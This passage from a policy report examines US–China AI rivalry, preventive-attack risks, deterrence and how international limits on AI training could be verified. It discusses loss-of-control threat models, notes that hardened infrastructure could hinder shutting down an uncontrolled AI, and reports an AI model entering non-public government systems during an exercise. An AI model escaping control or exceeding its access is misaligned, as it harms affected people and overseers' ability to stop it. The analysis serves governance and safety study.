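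The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how much has to go right. Delaney says that whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would improve the chance of solving alignment, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thought alignment almost impossible without a long pause might accept a risk of war that others would reject.

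### The trap for a country that races

Three months before the MAIM paper appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024) used much the same reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue against an American race to superintelligence. People who want to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow from these assumptions, without trying to show that superintelligence is possible or that it would decide a war.

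If both assumptions are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its existence, because a decisive advantage over a nuclear power means being able to defeat its nuclear deterrent. It would then be rational for China to attack before the project finished, perhaps in a limited way that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and each undermines the case for racing:

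- China might not have realised what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and America has nobody to beat.
- America might keep its project secret. But the project would need too many chips, people and power stations, and even the original Manhattan Project had Soviet spies in it.
- China might not attack because it thought it could still win. But then the race would be very close, and America would have no spare time for safety.

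They argue similarly that a system able to overpower every army on Earth would be extraordinarily dangerous if it escaped human control. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they add that the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would make AI harder to control.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. That is much less trust than most of the models of racing and pausing require, because Katzke and Futerman treat even a successful race as nearly a disaster for the winner.

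Another of their examples is less reassuring. An American government believes there is a 10 per cent chance it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America doesn't. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would change its mind only if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence by more than half.

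*The Manhattan Trap* is a very strong argument against people who expect superintelligence to bring total victory. It is weaker against someone who wants a modest lead, or who thinks the advantage would be large but not decisive. The first of the three escape routes also covers more cases than Katzke and Futerman allow. On the public evidence, the Chinese government isn't racing to superintelligence now but might start later, and an American could reasonably want to finish before it starts. But a large, obvious American project is probably the thing most likely to make Beijing join the race.

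### What leaders believe

MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap* both depend on leaders taking superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war over it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to attack, either to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. It finds that the odds of an attack depend heavily on what leaders believe AGI will do. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, summed up the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

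Mazarr sees little sign of such beliefs so far, since American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest. Delaney adds that if influential people in China still doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence when an American company is close to building it, China might notice too late to make any threat.

But opinion may be shifting. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal warned of an intelligence explosion that could threaten human survival. On the American side, Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI expresses the kind of belief that makes a preventive attack look reasonable, although he probably meant it as a reason to compete harder.

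Clark sees a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. Telling leaders how powerful AI could become may help them prepare, but it may also give them a reason to attack. This is awkward for people who call the rivalry a distraction, because they want governments to take superintelligence more seriously.

The effect of warnings about superintelligence probably depends on which part leaders accept. A leader who believes that superintelligence would let its owner rule the world has reason to sabotage the rival's project and hurry their own. A leader who believes that nobody could control it also has reason to sabotage the rival, but none to continue their own project, so the two governments could both gain by stopping. Warnings about loss of control should therefore be less dangerous than promises of decisive victory, although leaders who hear both may believe only the promises.

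### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, argues in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that whether peace lasts depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that wrongly expected a rival's AI to disarm it might attack to prevent that.

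Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups. A country can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail. It can threaten to retaliate, so that even a successful attack would bring too much harm to the attacker. Or it can reassure its rival, so that holding off looks more attractive.

Protection doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise, but a country has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. It also works badly against cheap attacks. Suppose stopping a rival's project is worth 100 to the attacker and an attempt costs 1. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If the attacker also expects a punishment of 50 if identified, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of being identified, the chance of success has to be above 11 per cent. If identification is 80 per cent likely, it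 has to be above 41 per cent. This is why Mueller puts so much weight on being able to identify attackers. He also thinks that improving this ability would not make anyone else less safe.

Threats of retaliation are most credible against large attacks, such as missile strikes, which nobody could launch at the United States anonymously, and less credible against small or deniable ones. Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough to deter an attack, because a country losing the race would gladly accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for equal damage to the leader's. An exact red line makes a threat more credible, but the rival also learns how far it can safely go.

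Reassurance gets less attention, but Mueller thinks it belongs in any account of deterrence, because leaders compare attacking with what they expect to happen if they do nothing. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would only get worse. Chinese leaders who expected a final defeat in AI might feel the same. To reassure them, the United States could share some technology, be more open about its plans or even leave some of its AI infrastructure open to attack, as the MAIM paper recommends. Mueller doubts the last option would be easy, because the infrastructure is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies. He also warns that a country cannot change its reputation quickly, and that rivals pay more attention to actions than to words.

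These approaches partly conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller therefore starts with the steps that conflict least: fixing obvious weaknesses, talking to China about shared risks, and not exaggerating the military power that AGI would bring. He admits that the American government has less influence over such exaggeration than AI companies do, since the companies attract investors by making large promises.

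Mueller is fairly optimistic about peace. Wars between states have been rare for 80 years, even though many states have hated each other, and he sees no reason for deterrence to fail over AI unless leaders start to think the world is much more dangerous. He also suggests that China may be content to let Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use, in which case an attack would only hinder China's plan. But he wrote in 2025 and did not expect AGI before the 2030s. If AGI comes within a year or two, a country would have little time to protect a whole industry or earn a rival's trust.

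### Riding out the race

Mueller has since developed the case for resilience, the ability to absorb an attack or shock and recover. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, borrow from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to counter its opponents' new military uses of AI. Their priority is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave leaders with choices afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

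Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, has much in common with this. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also improve intelligence on AI, keep America close to the front, and prepare society for AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and accidents. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) similarly argues for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

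A country that can withstand its rival's success has less to fear from coming second. That makes a preventive attack less tempting and, in the models of racing, makes it easier for both sides to hold back. Resilience is also useful whether or not superintelligence arrives, and a government can start building it without China's agreement.

Mazarr is confident because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no country ever faces a single moment of defeat. If AI research speeds up sharply, as forecasts with the shortest timelines assume, a country might not have time to adapt to one step before the next. Gradual progress is a problem for MAIM, however, because it makes MAIM's red line hard to recognise.

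Resilience can also make an uncontrolled AI more dangerous. Mazarr suggests hiding, spreading out and defending parts of the AI infrastructure so that no foreign power could disable it. The same measures would make it harder for people to shut down a system they had lost control of. MAIM is better in this respect because, under MAIM, states would keep their AI projects visible and easy to disrupt. A government that wanted protection from both China and its own AI would need data centres that foreigners could not easily disable but that its own officials could always switch off.

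### Rivalry as a safeguard

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, accept most of the distraction argument. They agree that people could lose control of superintelligence and that this would threaten every country. They disagree about what governments should do, because they think that if the US and China watch each other with suspicion, one might stop a reckless project that the other would have allowed at home. On this view, a Chinese intelligence officer looking for signs of runaway AI research in California is doing safety work, and a campaign to make both governments stop focusing on each other would remove a safeguard.

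That is a good answer to the claim that attention to a rival is always wasted, but a much weaker defense of the rivalry as it exists. Governments that define winning as market share, or spend a year arguing over Nvidia's sales, are not watching for an intelligence recursion or telling each other what they would do about one. Under MAIM, they would have to pay attention to the danger that worries the critics and accept limits on their own companies.

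*The Manhattan Trap* treats war and loss of control as results of the same race, which puts it closer to the claim that rivalry aggravates the danger. The Rideout strategy differs more from the distraction argument because it mainly aims to prevent conflict between states, which would be worthwhile even if alignment turned out to be easy. But it does not by itself slow a careless developer, and a country could follow it perfectly and still lose control of its own superintelligence.

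MAIM could at best delay such a developer, and the threat of sabotage alone is a poor way to do it because each side would have to guess what the other was building and might go to war over a wrong guess. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement.

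## Whether rivals can agree on limits and check them

Two governments that both feared losing control of AI might still keep building it, because each would want proof that the other had stopped. If nobody can check a promise to hold back, a government that keeps its promise may fall behind one that breaks it. This verification problem is the strongest practical objection to setting the rivalry aside.

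Checks don't have to be perfect to help. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 6 if both sides hold back, 7 if it races alone and 5 if both race. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat before it gains an advantage, and the other side then races too. Cheating is worth 7 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 6 once *d* is above 50 per cent. The more a government expects to gain from reaching superintelligence alone, the more reliable inspections have to be. If it thinks racing alone would bring near-total victory, worth 15 rather than 7, inspectors have to catch it more than 90 per cent of the time.

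How early inspectors can detect a violation matters as much as how likely they are to detect it. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification was good enough if it revealed a serious violation early enough to respond. The time available was usually months or years for missiles but might be only weeks for an intelligence explosion, so inspectors would have to catch the preparations.

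### What the Cold War rivals could check

The United States and the Soviet Union made several arms agreements while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. The agreements mostly limited things the other side could see.

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes, because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers, since satellites could photograph silos and submarine yards, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. By 1987 trust had improved enough for a treaty that put inspectors at the gates of missile factories, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

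Two other cases are less encouraging. The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly in laboratories that appeared to do ordinary medical research.

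Some limits on AI would be easier to check than others. A giant data centre is about as visible as a missile silo, but an improved training method is as easy to hide as an extra warhead. An AI laboratory could also hide a forbidden project within its ordinary work, as easily as a vaccine laboratory could hide work on biological weapons.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why states can control some technologies and not others. The answer depends on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to look closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is also deeply built in, a close look reveals a great deal unrelated to the inspection. Agreement is hardest when both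 conditions hold.

Limits on AI are hard to check because military and civilian uses look alike and inspections could expose secrets. The same model on the same chips can translate a menu or plan an air strike, and the building that houses the chips looks the same from outside either way. To tell the difference, an inspector might have to read the company's code, its training data and its customers' requests. Doing so would also reveal trade secrets, military plans and weaknesses that a hostile state could use in a cyberattack.

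However, an agreement on loss of control avoids part of this problem. Its members would not need to know whether a model was for soldiers or for hospitals, because a superintelligence that escaped from a hospital project would be just as dangerous. Inspectors would only need to know whether anyone was training a model above an agreed size. Training used to be fairly easy to distinguish from everyday use because it made thousands of chips exchange data constantly. This is getting harder because developers now do much of their training by having a model produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, and most of that looks like serving customers. Inspections could still expose secrets.

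Vaynman and Volpe suggest an alternative for AGI, a "cartel" in which the leading states and companies would manage the technology among themselves and keep others from getting it. The nuclear non-proliferation system is a precedent. Vaynman and Andrew Coe argued in 2015 that the superpowers had colluded in creating it because both gained from having fewer nuclear states. A cartel needs less inspection than a disarmament treaty because it mainly restricts sales and transfers to outsiders, which are easier to see than what happens inside a laboratory. It also gives companies a reason to take part, since they would face fewer competitors.

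A cartel would be a strange arrangement for the United States and China today. Chinese companies would have to stop publishing their best models for anyone to download. Washington would have to treat China as a partner, though its chip controls exist to hold China back. Above all, a cartel limits the number of developers in the race without slowing its members. It might still be a useful first step, because three or four developers can watch one another more easily than thirty can.

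### What inspectors could count

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues assumed that states would trust each other very little and spend heavily on cheating. They still concluded that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement on large-scale AI without speculative advances in technology.

The largest data centres are hard to hide, as supporters of MAIM point out, but smaller ones are easier to hide. Ten thousand H100s need roughly 14 megawatts with cooling, which a large factory could use without attracting attention. Those chips could do 10²⁴ operations in about three days.

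**Chip inventories.** Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory and later visit data centres to check that they are still where they were installed. Older chips are harder to trace, and smuggled ones would be missing from any record of legal sales. China would also have to let inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips.

**Reported training runs.** A developer could declare what its chips are doing and keep sealed records, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched the records. If that computer could output only "match" or "no match", the inspectors would learn almost nothing else about the model.

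Inspectors can detect a banned run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for such a run. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, and the records on each are accurate, the chance that they pick none of the 5,000 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. But they can only sample chips they know about, so the checks depend on a complete inventory.

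A RAND report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. If each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have a 95 per cent chance. But a hidden data centre full of unregistered chips would escape the first three, and the other three would have a 78 per cent chance of exposing it. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced a determined attempt to defeat them.

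A complete halt to large training runs would be easier to check than a rule that developers must be careful, because any large run would violate the halt. To enforce a rule about care, inspectors would have to judge whether a company's testing was thorough, and the review of Anthropic's own safety case shows how difficult that is even with the company's help. However, the game-theoretic case for acting alone supports careful development, which is harder to check, much better than it supports a halt.

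### Better algorithms on ordinary chips

The biggest gap in all these schemes is that they count hardware, and better methods let a developer do more with less of it. Suppose, as in the earlier example on chip controls, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations when an agreement begins, the table shows how long 16 H100s would need to reach it as methods improve.

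| Years after the agreement | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 495 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 55 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 8 months |

Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, which satellites cannot find. An agreement that worked at first could therefore become unenforceable within about six years, even if nobody made another chip.

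The speed in the table is probably too high, because researchers test new methods on large numbers of chips and an agreement would take many of these away. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they could look for better methods inside data centres that are officially serving customers. States could lower the limits every year to keep up, but this would gradually bring ordinary businesses and universities under inspection. Limits on compute are more likely to gain several years than to solve the problem permanently.

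### A draft treaty and a national ban

Four researchers at MIRI have written a full text for such an agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence but let people go on using existing models. The draft works roughly as follows:

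- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.
- Owners must register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.
- Members outlaw research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

The cap is about a sixth of the training run calculated at the start of this report, so it would stop every leading developer. One H100 would take 79 years to reach the cap and 16 would take five years, so the draft can leave out very small groups of chips for now.

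The ban on research is meant to close the gap left by better algorithms. It would be the hardest part to enforce, because a new training method may fit on a single page. Governments would have to question scientists about their work, which would also make the ban the part that worries people most.

Under the draft, a country suspected of cheating would face demands for inspection, then trade restrictions and other sanctions. If a project seemed close to superintelligence, members could sabotage it, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy the facility, even in a country that had never joined. This makes the draft a lot like MAIM. The main difference is that states would agree on the red line beforehand and inspectors would determine when someone had crossed it, so an attack over a misunderstanding would be less likely. If the United States or China cheated, the draft would give the other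 members a clearer reason to act, but they would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and the draft does little to make that safer.

Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would work if states adopted it immediately, but they expected progress in AI to weaken it. They also accepted that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

A national law has the opposite weakness. American courts could enforce it without inspecting anything abroad, but because it would apply only in the US, it would not restrain China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. That November, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence'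 Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, in the magazine Reason, objected that the bill's definitions were far too wide. Under such a pause, an American lead of three to six months would soon disappear.

The two proposals would work better together than separately. A president who signed the treaty would need a law like this one to bind American companies, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a treaty that Washington had no power to enforce at home. Casar's narrower idea, a ban on AI that builds better AI, is aimed more directly at preventing an intelligence explosion. But like MAIM's red line, it would be hard to check in another country, especially since a company can automate its research without buying more chips.

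### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Nothing the two governments have announced limits AI development, so none of it needs this kind of verification. In its fact sheet on the September summit, the White House promised only that the Super Intelligence Dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange by November, and that the new channel would cover "SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

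According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China's State Council published almost the same sentences but used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the phrase "AI incidents". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is harmless here, but if a treaty limited "superintelligence" and the two governments used different words for it, they could easily be promising different things.

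By mid-November the governments had still not publicly defined an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also reports that in June, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell anyone if the server had been in Beijing. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. An official could argue that the Australian incident did not meet that standard.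 EconoTimes also summarises an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Bessent described slightly larger ambitions on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could matter for verification later, because inspectors from the two countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous test result. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that there was no commitment to slow development.

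Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account mentions no rules for the incident channel and no session of the dialogue.

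It also does not mention the military agreement that Bessent announced. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the same interview, which AsiaOne reports, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise is much narrower, since an AI system could choose hundreds of targets after a human had approved the operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

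A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would be almost impossible to check. An officer who studies a plan for an hour and one who presses "approve" after two seconds leave much the same record, and no armed force would let a rival watch its command centre to see which had happened. The promise may still be worth something because both governments have their own reasons to keep it, but neither has such a simple reason to stop improving its models.

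### Whether rivalry prevented an agreement or produced the talks

Rivalry may have prevented a real agreement. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The November chip rules probably also made agreement harder. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, so the leaders might prefer to start there (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

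On the other reading, there would have been no talks without the rivalry. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* that in early September Bessent gave his warning about China winning the AI race. Within two weeks he was negotiating the incident channel with Chinese officials. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI discussions took place within that month's trade consultations. Those consultations existed because the two countries were already in dispute.

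The second reading explains the talks better than the first explains their lack of results. The United States has no binding agreement on superintelligence with Britain or Japan either, and it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. If rivalry were the main obstacle to limits, it should have found them easier to agree on with its friends. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios objects to international control in general, and presumably would even if China had no AI industry.

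China's position is different but not obviously more helpful. Its foreign ministry said in September that it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A UN process would give more countries a say but would probably be slow. Beijing has also not said publicly that it would open its data centres to foreign inspectors, which any serious limit would require.

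The difficulty of verification only partly explains the lack of limits. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also discussed nuclear weapons, an area where Washington and Moscow have more than 50 years' experience of checking each other. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no new arms control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Being able to check limits does not make governments want them, though governments that do want limits still need a way to check them.

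Rivals can start working out how to check compliance before they agree on what to limit. Kyle Chan, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests beginning with technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. These could include testing a sealed inspection computer or a tamper-proof chip record. In the summer of 1958, American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and their governments signed a test ban five years later.
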